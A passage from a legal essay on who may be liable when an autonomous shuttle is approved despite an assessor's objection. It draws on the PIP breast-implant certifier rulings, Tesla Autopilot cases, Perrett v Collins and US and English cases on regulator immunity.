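Marchant wants to solve two problems. Judges and jurors have trouble deciding whether complex software was reasonably safe, and a standard would give them something to compare it with. Manufacturers also have little reason to commit to the standards. Marchant found that no maker of autonomous vehicles had publicly promised to conform to any of the main ones, but a company might do so if it expected some protection in court.

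The proposal works well when a standard covers the relevant danger. If a standard required a shuttle to detect a pedestrian at 40 metres in heavy rain, passing the test would be good evidence that the developer took care, and skipping it would be good evidence of carelessness. The proposal works less well for UL 4600. That standard sets no limit on acceptable risk, so the shuttle's developer could conform to it despite the gap in the wet-night evidence.

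In its defence, Tesla relied on guidance from SAE, an engineering society, that drivers decide when and where to use driver assistance. But Marchant notes that SAE's standard on levels of automation is meant to describe systems, not to prescribe how safe they must be, and expects it to have limited relevance in a product liability case. A document like this shouldn't give a manufacturer much protection, because it doesn't cover whether the manufacturer's design is safe.

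Courts in Florida have disagreed about how much protection compliance provides. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a state appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash, partly because it found that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards. Four months later, Judge Bloom allowed them in *Benavides*. She pointed to evidence that Tesla knew about the dangers and could have fixed them, which the *Banner* record appeared to lack. Tesla argues that the two records were essentially the same, and the appeals court in *Benavides* may have to decide whether they were.

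The cases Marchant collects support Judge Bloom's general approach, whoever is right about the records. Courts have allowed punitive damages against companies that met industry standards but knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn people or fix it. An assessor's objection can give a company that knowledge. If the shuttle's developer met every standard and the assessor then identified a gap in the wet-night evidence, its compliance would still help it defend the brakes and steering, but shouldn't excuse it from dealing with the gap.

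Courts should also limit how much a departure from a standard counts against a developer. A small developer might depart from a standard for a good reason, such as using a newer sensor that the standard doesn't cover. A court should let the developer explain why its design is at least as safe.

Marchant raises most of the practical questions that remain. The main standards cover different aspects of safety, so a company might meet two and ignore the rest. Industry experts write much of the text, which could make it lenient. When Marchant wrote, no outside body certified conformity with any of the main autonomous vehicle standards, so a jury might have to judge this highly technical question itself. An independent assessor's report could help, but only if the jury sees the objections as well as the favourable parts.

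### Does fear of disclosure discourage frank assessments?

If an assessor's criticism can later appear in court, a developer may prefer not to have it in writing. The developer could ask for comments by phone, hire an assessor known for mild language, or leave operation on wet nights out of the assessor's instructions. The assessor might also soften a finding to keep the client.

Congress had a similar worry about the NTSB. Judge Bloom quoted an earlier court, which said the Board should be able to "speak freely", because anyone who could use its reports in a lawsuit would have a strong motive to influence them. American courts also generally don't allow later safety improvements as proof of negligence or a defect, so that companies aren't punished for making repairs. These rules make sense, but the orders in *Benavides* cite no measurements of how much franker the Board's reports are as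 a result.

Giving private assessors the same protection would probably be a mistake. In NTSB cases, injured people can still use the investigators' factual reports, but the shuttle assessor's report may be the only independent examination of the wet-night evidence. Hiding it would protect a developer that had ignored a good warning, and might give the developer less reason to act on the next one.

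Companies can sometimes keep a report confidential under legal privilege by having their lawyers commission it. Privilege generally protects legal advice and preparation for a lawsuit, so it is less likely to cover a routine safety assessment that the developer needed anyway. A developer could also hardly expect to keep a report secret from everyone else after giving it to a regulator to win approval.

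Courts can reduce the fear of disclosure by treating a good response to criticism as evidence of care. Suppose the shuttle's assessor writes that the evidence of safety on wet nights is inadequate, and the developer suspends the service in heavy rain until it has tested the cameras. If someone is later hurt for another reason, this record should help the developer's defence. A developer that avoided asking about rain would have no such record, and the pedestrian's lawyer could ask why the assessor's instructions covered only dry weather.

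## Can the assessor be liable?

The pedestrian could also sue the shuttle's assessor. That claim would probably fail, because the assessor found the gap in the wet-night evidence and reported it. An assessor who had carelessly passed the shuttle would be at much greater risk of liability. The client could also bring a separate claim against either assessor.

The best guide is the long litigation over French breast implants, in which patients and distributors sued the company that had certified the manufacturer. The certifier's work was much like the shuttle assessor's, because both had to judge a manufacturer largely from its records. Their legal positions differ more, because the certifier was a notified body whose certificate the manufacturer needed to sell its implants in the EU, whereas the shuttle's assessor could only advise.

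### What does the assessor owe its client?

The contract sets most of the assessor's duties to its client, the developer, usually including a duty to work with reasonable care and skill. The developer might claim the cost of withdrawing the shuttle from service if the assessor carelessly passed it, or the fares lost while an objection stood if the assessor carelessly raised a baseless one. The assessor would have a good defence if the developer's own engineers had known about a fault and kept quiet.

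Assessors also use contracts to limit such claims. TÜV Rheinland (2024), a German certifier separate from TÜV SÜD, owes its services only to the client under its French general terms. Third parties are outside the contract unless the certifier and client name them in writing, and the terms broadly exclude liability for damages on any legal ground. French courts can disregard such an exclusion if the certifier was grossly negligent.

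Even without a clear exclusion of liability, a court may doubt that an assessor who charged a modest fee agreed to cover an enormous loss. In *Sundance Cruises v. American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), the owner of a cruise ship that had hit a rock and sunk claimed $264 million from the ship's classification society, a body that inspects ships and certifies that they meet its technical rules. The society had charged $85,000. A US appeals court rejected the claim, partly because it inferred from the difference between the two amounts that neither side had intended the society to take on such a risk.

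An injured pedestrian has not agreed to any of these terms. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 also prevents a business from using a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. But the pedestrian must still show that the assessor owed a duty of care to someone it had never dealt with.

### The PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) told its certifier that it filled its implants with a medical silicone gel made by Nusil. From October 2002, it secretly used an industrial gel in many of them. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, French inspectors discovered this in March 2010. Health authorities then advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they might rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

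TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system since 1997 and the design of the implants since 2004. TÜV Rheinland became an obvious target for claims because PIP went into liquidation two weeks after the inspection. PIP's insurance paid out no more than €3 million in total, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*.

PIP had deceived the certifier too, and TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that the criminal courts convicted PIP and its managers of that fraud. But a victim of fraud may still have been careless in missing it, so the convictions didn't settle the patients' claims.

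### Does the assessor owe strangers a duty?

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that it should have inspected PIP without warning and checked its purchase records. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body.

In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who ultimately receive the device. It has no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records, but if there are signs that a device may not comply, the body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court still regarded the manufacturer as primarily responsible (Wery, 2017, *Dispositif médical non conforme*).

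National law determines whether a notified body that fails in this duty must pay damages. It may not treat these claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible to win. Schmitt lost in June 2017 because the German courts had found no signs that should have made the certifier suspicious.

English courts would first ask whether it is fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty of care on the assessor. They have reached different answers for different kinds of harm.

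In 1986, the cargo ship *Nicholas H* developed cracks in its hull during a voyage. A surveyor from its classification society first recommended permanent repairs in dry dock, but the shipowners resisted because of the cost, and the surveyor let the ship sail with temporary repairs. It sank about a week later with cargo worth around $6 million. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock* (1995), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the society owed no duty of care to the cargo's owners, even assuming the surveyor had been careless.

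The judges reasoned that international rules already divided the risks between shipowners and cargo owners, who bought insurance accordingly, and that a duty would add another layer of insurance and legal costs. They also noted that the society was a non-profit body working for safety at sea, and worried that such societies might refuse to survey the ships that most needed surveying if they could be held liable. One of the five judges dissented.

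*Perrett v Collins* (1998) reached the opposite result. Collins had built a light aircraft from a kit and fitted a gearbox that didn't suit its propeller. An inspector from a flying association certified it as airworthy. The aircraft crashed on a test flight and injured Perrett, a passenger. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector and the association owed Perrett a duty of care, because he had suffered bodily injury rather than a commercial loss that a treaty had already allocated, and because the law required the inspection in order to protect people like him. The court decided only whether there was a duty, not whether the inspector had been careless.

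The pedestrian in the shuttle case is in a position much closer to Perrett's than to the cargo owners'. The main difference from Perrett's case is that Collins couldn't lawfully fly without the certificate, while the shuttle's developer could overrule its assessor. A court might therefore hesitate to find that the assessor owed a duty if the report had no legal effect, but less so if the regulator normally relied on it. A shopkeeper who lost customers while the police closed the road would have a much weaker claim, because English courts rarely allow recovery for purely financial losses.

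Many American courts follow a rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the common law, about people who provide safety services to someone else. The rule applies even if the service is voluntary or free. If the provider should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third parties, it can be liable when its carelessness leads to physical harm. The injured person must also show one of the following:

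- The carelessness increased the risk.
- The provider had taken over a duty that its client owed to the injured person.
- The harm happened because the client or the injured person relied on the service.

An assessor who carelessly passed the shuttle would not have made its cameras any worse in the rain, so the pedestrian's claim against the assessor would probably depend on showing that someone relied on the assessment. The pedestrian had never heard of the assessor, but the developer may have started the night service only because the assessor passed it. If the developer had overruled the assessor's objection, it could hardly say that it had relied on the assessor's work.

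### What should the certifier have noticed?

The French courts took a decade to agree that TÜV Rheinland had been at fault. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts that a commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeals court reversed that decision, and the Cour de cassation set the reversal aside in 2018. Further claims went through the courts at the same time, and the Cour de cassation ruled on several of them on 25 May 2023.

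The evidence against the certifier was in PIP's purchase records. PIP's purchases of Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 it bought none, but it still made about 20,000 of the implants. PIP removed its purchases of the industrial gel from its records, but it didn't invent purchases of Nusil gel in their place.

The certifier's auditors visited PIP between 24 and 26 November 2004. They and their colleagues checked its purchasing department during audits from then until 2009. The Cour de cassation upheld the conclusion that the missing gel was an obvious anomaly, which justified a surprise visit. Asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would also have shown that PIP was using something else.

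TÜV Rheinland argued that this reasoning turned an audit into an accounting investigation. Auditors normally check samples, and PIP bought many materials for several kinds of implant. To find the shortfall, the auditors would have had to isolate one gel, work out how much each product needed, and allow for stock left over from earlier years.

That argument would be strong if PIP had bought 10% too little gel, but it is much weaker for a year with no purchases and 20,000 implants, although the judges had the advantage of knowing which material to look for. Under *Schmitt*, the certifier didn't have to examine the purchase records without a reason, but once its auditors had checked them, it could not easily argue that the missing gel wasn't a sign of a problem.

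Another ruling from the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), dealt with the certifier's French sister company, which had supplied most of the auditors. The auditors had found repeated problems with sterilisation and with how PIP handled complaints, but played them down and recommended keeping the certificate. The sister company had also grown close to PIP and helped set the certifier's fee. The court upheld the finding that the sister company was also at fault. An individual assessor or subcontractor therefore can't assume that only the body named on the certificate will have to pay.

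German courts have treated the same certifier differently from French courts. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour, and adds that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts also rejected claims. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted in 2020 that patients could in principle claim damages from a notified body, so a missing legal basis doesn't fully explain why claimants lost there. The French courts could draw on a criminal investigation that had reconstructed the gel purchases, which may explain part of the difference. An assessor who does the same work in several countries could therefore be liable in only one of them.

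### Do regulators' warnings count as signs?

The French appeals court in Aix-en-Provence had also relied on warnings from regulators. In May 2000, US authorities refused to let PIP sell these silicone implants. France suspended them in December 2000, then lifted the suspension in April 2001 after PIP supplied documents. British authorities told their German counterparts about ruptures.

TÜV Rheinland disputed all of this. It said that nobody had sent it the US decision, and that the warnings, because of their date, place or subject, were not signs that these implants didn't comply. It added that none of the warnings was about the gel.

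The Cour de cassation treated the warnings as unnecessary to the result because the purchase records were enough to establish fault, so it didn't decide who was right. It treated an American warning letter about PIP's saline implants and a critical Australian inspection the same way in the companion ruling. The rulings therefore don't establish whether a notified body must act on another regulator's doubts.

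The certifier was right that a refusal in 2000 can't have been a sign of a fraud that began in 2002. A suspension that the regulator lifts after seeing more documents may even be reassuring. But a certifier that knows several regulators have had doubts about a manufacturer has a reason to examine the manufacturer's records more carefully. It would be unfair to blame the certifier for missing a confidential decision, unless it could easily have learned of the decision by asking.

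The shuttle's assessor could ask the developer in writing to list every refusal, suspension and warning the shuttle had received in other countries. If the developer disclosed that another regulator had refused the shuttle because its cameras failed in heavy rain, the assessor would need to examine the cameras or explain why the refusal didn't matter. If the developer lied, the assessor would have a much better defence.

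### When did the fault start to cause harm?

An assessor is liable only for harm that a careful assessment would have prevented. The court in Aix had ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate people for the whole period from April 2001 to March 2010. The Cour de cassation quashed that part of the judgment because it contradicted the Aix court's own findings. PIP started using the industrial gel only in late 2002, and the audit at which the certifier should have noticed the anomaly took place in November 2004. A woman who received her implants in 2003 would have received the same ones even if that audit had been perfect.

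The Paris appeals court had made the opposite mistake by holding the certifier liable only from 1 September 2006, after more problems had accumulated. The Cour de cassation also found this inconsistent with the Paris judges' own recognition that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004.

Both appeals courts thought a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the industrial gel only when they knew auditors were coming. That made causation unusually easy to establish. Most careful assessments end only with a question or a request for more tests, and a court has to guess what would have happened next.

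The certifier also denied causing harm outside Europe, where countries make their own decisions about medical devices. The Cour de cassation let claims from those countries succeed. The CE mark gave foreign buyers confidence, and authorities in Colombia, Brazil and Mexico had acted after the French alert, so the judges could infer that an earlier suspension in Europe would have stopped sales outside Europe sooner. A company that exported the shuttle relying on a European assessment could expose its assessor to similar claims.

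Each claimant also had to prove that she had received the certified product. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) rejected 6,205 claimants, nearly a third of the total, because their documents didn't show this. People hurt by an autonomous system could have the same difficulty if the operator hadn't recorded which software version was running at the time.

### How much has the certifier had to pay?

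The French courts recognised losses beyond ruptured implants. In the Paris case, most of the women whose claims succeeded received a provisional €3,000 for anxiety and €3,000 for the violation of their right to have their health respected. The anxiety award covered women whose implants had shown no problems, because they had to live with uncertainty and a higher risk of complications. Distributors could also claim for damage to their reputations.

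Larger awards followed individual assessments. In February 2023, the Aix court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). In January 2024, a court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them from Great Britain, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros in breast implant* (2024). That also averages about €16,500 each. The company's lawyer criticised the decision and recommended an appeal.

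The May 2023 rulings left the findings of fault in place but sent the questions about the period of liability, which affect much of the money at stake, to the appeals court in Lyon. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, that court also received the claims of more than 200 women that a Versailles court had rejected. It's unclear whether the Lyon court has ruled since. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two further Cour de cassation rulings from 2024, which again held that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect.

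### If the assessor passes the shuttle

If the assessor had written that the shuttle was safe enough in all weather, in Britain the pedestrian could rely on *Perrett* to argue that the assessor owed a duty to people on the shuttle's route.

The pedestrian would then have to show that a competent assessor would have objected. The test log would be the equivalent of PIP's purchase records. It recorded so little driving on wet nights that a minute's calculation would have shown the gap. An assessor who had the log and didn't do that calculation, or a similar one, would find it very hard to defend that omission. One who did it and accepted good camera tests as further evidence might have made a reasonable judgement, even if it turned out to be wrong.

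The claim could still fail on causation, because the pedestrian would need to show that an objection would probably have kept the shuttle off the road that night. It would fail if the regulator would have approved the service anyway and the developer would have gone ahead. The regulator's staff might have to give evidence about how they would have responded to an objection. The assessor's defence would be stronger if the regulator had a record of approving systems over assessors' objections than if it had usually followed their advice.

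If the claim succeeded, the assessor would probably share the damages with the developer and perhaps the operator. A British court can divide them according to how responsible each was, and the developer would normally pay more because it built the shuttle and chose to launch it. But the pedestrian can usually collect the full amount from any one of them, so if the developer had gone bankrupt, as PIP did, the assessor could end up paying the developer's share too.

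### If the assessor objects and the developer goes ahead

The assessor in the original example is much less likely to be liable. It did its job, so the pedestrian would struggle to show a breach of duty. The developer and the regulator both knew about the objection and went ahead, so it would also be hard to blame the assessor for their decision.

That protection depends on what the assessor did after writing the objection. The surveyor of the *Nicholas H* first asked for the right repairs, then gave way to the owners. If he had been inspecting a ferry and passengers had drowned, his original recommendation would have been strong evidence against him, because it showed he understood the danger. The shuttle's assessor would have the same problem if it withdrew its finding about wet nights because the developer was in a hurry.

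The assessor's liability is less clear if it learns that the developer never gave the regulator the report. Under the British code of practice, assessors should warn the safety authority where appropriate, but their contracts often require confidentiality. A court might decide that an assessor who knew people were in danger should have spoken up. Or it might find no duty to protect strangers from a client who ignored the assessor's advice, since English law rarely makes people liable for failing to stop someone else from causing harm. A clause that lets the assessor send unresolved safety objections to the regulator would avoid most of this problem, and assessors should ask for one before they start work.

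### Caps, insurance and willingness to assess

A contractual cap on liability protects the assessor well against its client but much less reliably against an injured stranger. French law is less settled than British law on whether the cap binds strangers. In France, people outside a contract may sue over a breach of it that harmed them, as the Cour de cassation repeated in the PIP case. In July 2024, the court's commercial chamber held that the contract's limits on liability can apply to outsiders who sue on this basis. That case concerned damage to a machine, so it is uncertain whether the same limits would apply to an injured pedestrian. The limits would matter less if the assessor had also broken a duty imposed by law, as TÜV Rheinland had.

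The developer could promise to reimburse the assessor for strangers' claims, but that promise is worth little if the developer goes bankrupt, and it could make the assessor less careful. Insurance is more dependable, although assessors' policies typically cover only claims made during the policy year, however old the work. TÜV Rheinland was still in court in 2023 over an audit from 2004. A small assessor that closed down after passing the shuttle would therefore need to keep paying for insurance for years.

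Assessments of novel systems are hard to insure because nobody knows how often assessors get them wrong. Suppose an assessor charges €50,000 and a successful claim would cost €20 million. If 1 in 1,000 assessments leads to such a claim, the expected cost is €20,000, and the assessor can still make a profit. If 1 in 100 does, the expected cost is €200,000, four times the fee. An insurer can use past claims to tell which rate is closer for lifts or ordinary trains, but it has very few claims to go on for driverless shuttles.

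Assessors may respond to liability by charging more, refusing the work or narrowing it. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a law firm's comment on the 2013 judgment, predicted that certifiers would need to review their insurance and pass the cost on to manufacturers, and that certification would become slower and more expensive. But it attributed the delays partly to new EU requirements, such as surprise inspections, which certifiers had to meet whatever the courts decided. The prediction is plausible, but it doesn't show what effect liability actually had.

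Narrowing the assessment may be the most dangerous of these responses. An assessor worried about lawsuits could agree to examine the shuttle's brakes and steering but not its performance in the rain. The report would be accurate, and the assessor would probably be safe from a claim over an accident on a wet night, but nobody independent would have examined the biggest gap in the evidence.

Liability also offsets the pressure to please the developer, because an assessor may have to pay an injured pedestrian. But it could make assessors too strict. An assessor who carelessly passes a system can face large claims from third parties, while the client's claim over a careless objection is usually capped. Assessors might therefore object to good systems to protect themselves.

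Lawmakers can keep some of this pressure without making every report a bankruptcy risk for a small firm. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to have appropriate liability insurance unless their member state takes on the liability, though it doesn't specify an amount. EU shipping law goes further. When a classification society inspects ships on a government's behalf and its negligence injures someone, the government may have to compensate the victim and can then recover the money from the society. The government may cap what the society repays, but at no less than €4 million for deaths and injuries. A similar arrangement for autonomous systems would let insurers price the risk, and an injured pedestrian's compensation wouldn't depend on how much money the assessor has.

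## Can the regulator be liable?

The pedestrian could complain that the regulator approved a shuttle an assessor had doubted. If the regulator had instead refused or publicly condemned a shuttle an assessor had passed, the developer could complain about lost business. American and English courts usually reject both claims, although a US regulator that skips a legally required step is more likely to be held liable. EU law gives companies a stronger claim when a state obstructs a certified product.

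### When is an American regulator immune?

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence much as they could sue a private person. But it excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", "whether or not the discretion involved be abused", so a regulator can make a careless decision and still be immune.

In 1973, a fire broke out in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 approaching Paris. The crew landed the aircraft, but most of the people on board died. The airline and victims' families sued the US government because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft using spot checks that didn't cover every part. The US Supreme Court decided the case, *United States v. Varig Airlines*, in 1984, together with a claim about another aircraft fire. *Collins v. United States*, a later appeals court opinion, notes that the planes didn't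 meet FAA standards and that the agency may never have inspected them.

The government still won. The FAA couldn't check everything, so it had to decide how to use its limited staff, and the Court held that this decision was a policy choice. The FAA's inspectors were immune too, because the programme let them decide how far to trust each manufacturer.

In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the government's argument that the discretionary function exception covered everything its regulatory programmes did. Kevan Berkovitz had caught polio from a dose of vaccine he swallowed at two months old, and was left almost completely paralysed. His family claimed that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without the safety data the law required, and that another had released a batch it knew to be substandard.

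The Court first asked whether the employee had a choice. If a law, regulation or policy dictates what to do, there is no discretion to protect. If there was a choice, the Court then asked whether it was the kind that involves public policy, such as how to divide a limited budget.

The agency had to collect the data, so the exception didn't protect it if it had licensed the vaccine without them. The exception also didn't protect the agency if it had issued the licence without deciding whether the vaccine met the standards, or after deciding that it didn't. If the agency had checked the vaccine and wrongly concluded that it met the standards, the claim could proceed only if the officials had been applying scientific standards that left no room for policy judgement. The Court left that question to the trial judge.

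The claim about the batch depended on the agency's own policy. No regulation required the agency to test every batch, but the family said it had a policy of testing them all and blocking any that failed. If that policy left officials no choice, immunity didn't cover knowingly releasing a bad batch.

The family hadn't yet won their case. The Court was assuming that their allegations were true, and they still had to prove them and show that a private person would have been liable under state law for the same conduct.

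Aircraft certification remained a poor target for lawsuits even after *Berkovitz*. In 2012, a federal appeals court held that an FAA inspector's original certification of an aircraft was immune, according to Hall Approved's *Holbrook v. United States*. An American suing the government over a driverless car would have even more trouble finding a suitable decision to challenge, because NHTSA doesn't normally approve cars before sale. Its choice of which defects to investigate looks much like the FAA's choice of what to inspect. An exemption like Zoox's would be a better target if the agency had granted it without making the safety finding the law requires.

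### Why do English courts seldom find a duty?

English law gives regulators no general immunity from negligence claims. Claimants more often fail because they can't show that the regulator owed them a duty of care.

In *Philcox v Civil Aviation Authority* (1995), an aircraft owner sued the aviation regulator for carelessly certifying an aircraft that later crashed. The Court of Appeal held that the regulator owed the owner no duty. Its role was to protect the public from owners who neglected their aircraft, so the owner couldn't treat its supervision as a guarantee to himself. For the same reason, the shuttle's developer would struggle to sue the regulator for failing to notice that the developer's own evidence was weak.

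Liability also depends on the kind of loss. In *Reeman and Another v. Department of Transport and Others* (Court of Appeal, 1997), a government surveyor had made an arithmetical error when calculating a fishing boat's stability. The boat's buyers lost money when the department withdrew its certificate. Their claim failed because the certificate's purpose was to keep people safe at sea, not to establish the boat's value for buyers.

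Neither decision rules out a claim by the pedestrian, who suffered a physical injury and is one of the people the approval system is meant to protect. *Perrett v Collins*, the case about the kit aircraft with the wrong gearbox, also supports such a claim. The flying association that owed the passenger a duty was doing certification work on the regulator's behalf, and it would be odd if the regulator owed no duty when doing the same work itself.

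The pedestrian's biggest difficulty would be the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), police officers attended a crash on an icy road, then removed their warning sign and left. A driver died in another crash soon afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the police owed the driver no duty of care because they hadn't made the road more dangerous than they found it. Knowing about a danger and having the power to deal with it did not create a duty.

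The regulator would argue that it, too, had only failed to stop someone else's dangerous shuttle. The pedestrian could answer that the shuttle couldn't have lawfully run on the road without the approval, so the regulator had helped to create the danger. The pedestrian's argument seems a better fit for a system that requires advance permission, but no English court has decided the point for an autonomous vehicle.

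An authority can also take on a duty by assuming responsibility for someone. The regulator might do this if it personally assured a school that its pupils could safely cross in front of the shuttle. It is hard to predict when a court will find that an authority has assumed responsibility. Deka Chambers' *The private law liability of public authorities* (2022) describes a claim over sportswear stolen from a lorry after police had arrested its driver. The judge let the claim continue, calling the concept of assumed responsibility "somewhat elastic".

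### What did *Thames Trains* decide?

On 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains service passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit a high-speed train. The crash killed 31 people and injured about 400. Thames Trains wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated railway safety, to contribute to its payouts. These had reached £12 million by the time of the first ruling, according to BBC News.

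CMS's *Contribution Claim against the Health & Safety Executive (HSE)* explains that the track's owner had altered the signalling in 1995 and 1996. The owner asked HSE to approve the changes. HSE never did, but trains ran through the junction for three years. Thames Trains alleged that HSE had known in detail how dangerous the signalling was.

HSE asked the High Court to throw out the claim before trial, but Mr Justice Morland refused in 2002. He accepted that HSE owed no general duty to every passenger on the network, but rejected its argument for blanket immunity. If HSE had known about this danger for three years, a court might find that it owed a duty to the people hurt there. He also distinguished HSE from financial regulators, because its purpose was to prevent death and injury.

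The Court of Appeal agreed in 2003 that there "may be circumstances" in which HSE would owe accident victims a duty, as XpertHR's *Health and Safety Executive v Thames Trains Ltd* reports. HSE was then refused permission to take the case to the House of Lords, according to Insurance Times.

These rulings decided only that the claim wasn't hopeless enough to dismiss without a trial, and left open whether HSE owed a duty, had been careless or had to pay. The claim was also about HSE letting a danger continue, not about it giving approval. After *Tindall*, a similar claim based mainly on a regulator knowing of a danger and failing to act would be harder to win.

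### What if an official condemns a certified product?

The best European case on the opposite complaint is about the lifts mechanics use to raise cars. Lifts aren't autonomous, but the disagreement was a familiar one about operating conditions.

In 2000, a lock on a vehicle lift made by the Italian company AGM failed under a camper van in Finland, but nobody was hurt. Agence Europe's *Finland can be held responsible for damages to a company* (2007) reports that tests later found similar weaknesses in another model under unusual strain, such as when a vehicle was loaded from the wrong direction. Tarmo Lehtinen, an engineer at the Finnish ministry responsible for workplace safety, thought the European standard required the lifts to withstand this. The importer said the arms could hold any permitted load if the vehicle faced the right way.

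According to the European Court of Justice's *A.G.M* (2007), a colleague of Lehtinen's then proposed restricting the lifts, but the head of their department found the evidence insufficient. In January 2001, Lehtinen appeared on national television with his immediate superior's permission and said that the lifts could be an immediate danger and that AGM's notified body had misread the rules. The department took him off the case a month later. In June, the ministry decided it had no reason to act against AGM, which had by then corrected the fault in its new lifts.

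AGM sued both Finland and Lehtinen for its lost sales. According to the adviser's opinion to the court in *A.G.M.-COS.MET Srl v Suomen valtio and Tarmo Lehtinen* (Kokott, 2005), Finland replied that Lehtinen had deliberately contradicted the ministry's position and that the ministry had made this clear to the public.

The court held that an official's words bind the state if the audience could reasonably suppose, in the circumstances, that the official was speaking with the authority of the office. It left the Finnish court to apply the test. Relevant facts included whether Lehtinen had general responsibility for the subject, used official letterhead, gave interviews on ministry premises or said his opinion was personal. It also mattered whether the ministry had corrected any false impression as soon as it could.

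If the official's statements were attributable to Finland, they broke EU law. The lifts carried the CE mark, so Finland had to presume that they complied and could not obstruct their sale. It could have withdrawn them if it had established that they were dangerous, but it would have had to tell the European Commission immediately and give its reasons. Finland had done neither. Since the law provided this procedure, the state couldn't defend an informal warning as a health measure, and it couldn't rely on its official's freedom of speech.

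A state must pay compensation for a breach of EU law if the rule it broke gives rights to individuals, the breach is sufficiently serious and it directly caused the loss. The court found that the rule on certified machinery gave AGM rights. The breach was serious enough because Finland had no discretion to obstruct machinery it had to presume compliant. The Finnish court still had to decide whether the statements had caused the fall in sales. National law could set further conditions for compensation, but it couldn't exclude lost profits altogether. EU law allowed Lehtinen to be held personally liable but didn't require it.

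The judges never decided whether the lifts should have held a vehicle facing the wrong way. Laurent Vogel, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, told Agence Europe that the presumption of compliance was becoming a kind of guarantee for manufacturers acting in bad faith. He feared that officials would keep quiet about real dangers when a formal ban was too complicated. His objection is serious because mechanics were working under those lifts while the ministry decided. But a company also needs some protection from an official who announces a conclusion that the responsible department has rejected for lack of evidence.

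If the shuttle had full EU approval and a ministry engineer called it deadly in the rain, the developer could make the same argument as AGM. The ministry would be safer opening a formal investigation and saying only that it was examining the wet-night evidence. The argument is weaker for Tesla's driver assistance in countries that haven't accepted the Dutch approval. Those countries don't yet have to admit the system, so their officials' criticism probably doesn't obstruct sales that EU law entitles Tesla to make there.

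English negligence law is much less favourable to companies. In *Harris v Evans and Health and Safety Executive* (1998), an inspector had allegedly made excessive demands of a bungee-jumping business. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the business no duty of care, because the inspector's job was to protect the public. In 2009, the House of Lords similarly held that a health authority owed no duty of care to the owners of a nursing home it had wrongly forced to close.

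But in an earlier case, the owners of a guest house won £39,522 after a council officer threatened to close it unless they carried out building work that the law didn't require, according to The Independent's *Law Report* (1996). The outcome may have differed because the officer relied on threats instead of a formal order, so the owners had nothing to appeal against. A developer facing a formal refusal would normally have to appeal or seek judicial review, which can change the decision but doesn't usually compensate for the delay.

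American law would not help the developer much either. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims over policy choices, as well as claims for libel, slander and interference with contracts.

### Should regulators be immune?

One argument for immunity is that damages come from public money that could have paid for more inspectors. Claims against regulators may also help companies more than victims. Thames Trains was already responsible for compensating the injured passengers, so any contribution from HSE would have shifted part of the cost from the company to taxpayers.

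Liability might also make regulators too cautious. A regulator that treats a wrong approval as 4 times as bad as a wrong refusal would accept the sceptical reviewer's 83%. If fear of lawsuits made it treat a wrong approval as 9 times as bad, its threshold would rise to 90% and it would refuse. Claims like AGM's could make regulators less cautious, but only companies can bring them, so the night workers who lose their bus can't sue for a wrong refusal.

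The third argument is that courts should not make policy. Congress created the American exception to stop judges from "second-guessing" social, economic and political decisions through damages claims. A jury that has just heard from one injured pedestrian is badly placed to decide how many inspectors a country should employ, or whether running a night bus justifies some risk.

However, immunity can leave an injured person with nothing if the developer is bankrupt and the assessor did its job. It also removes a reason for the regulator to be careful. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because a central Treasury fund pays most awards under the American Act, so an agency that loses a case rarely pays from its own budget. That also weakens the argument that liability would frighten the agency into refusing everything.

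*State Liability*, a chapter on French law, notes that claimants often sue the state to make it explain why harm happened and to apportion blame, not just to get money. France has accepted broader state liability than the US. In 2016, its highest administrative court held that ordinary fault was enough to make the state liable for the drug regulator's failure to suspend Mediator, a diabetes drug that damaged patients' hearts.

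The American compromise protects policy choices but not breaches of mandatory rules. This keeps judges from setting safety policy while still holding officials to their instructions. But it can also expose an agency to more liability for making stricter commitments. An agency that commits to testing every batch may be liable if it knowingly releases a bad one, while an agency that promises only spot checks may be immune even if it never inspects the product. Rice (1985), in *United States v. Varig*, complained that the decision had further confused the law on negligent inspection. *Berkovitz* later cleared up only part of that confusion.

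### How did the shuttle's regulator reach its decision?

The pedestrian's chances depend less on whether the regulator was wrong about wet nights than on how it made the mistake.

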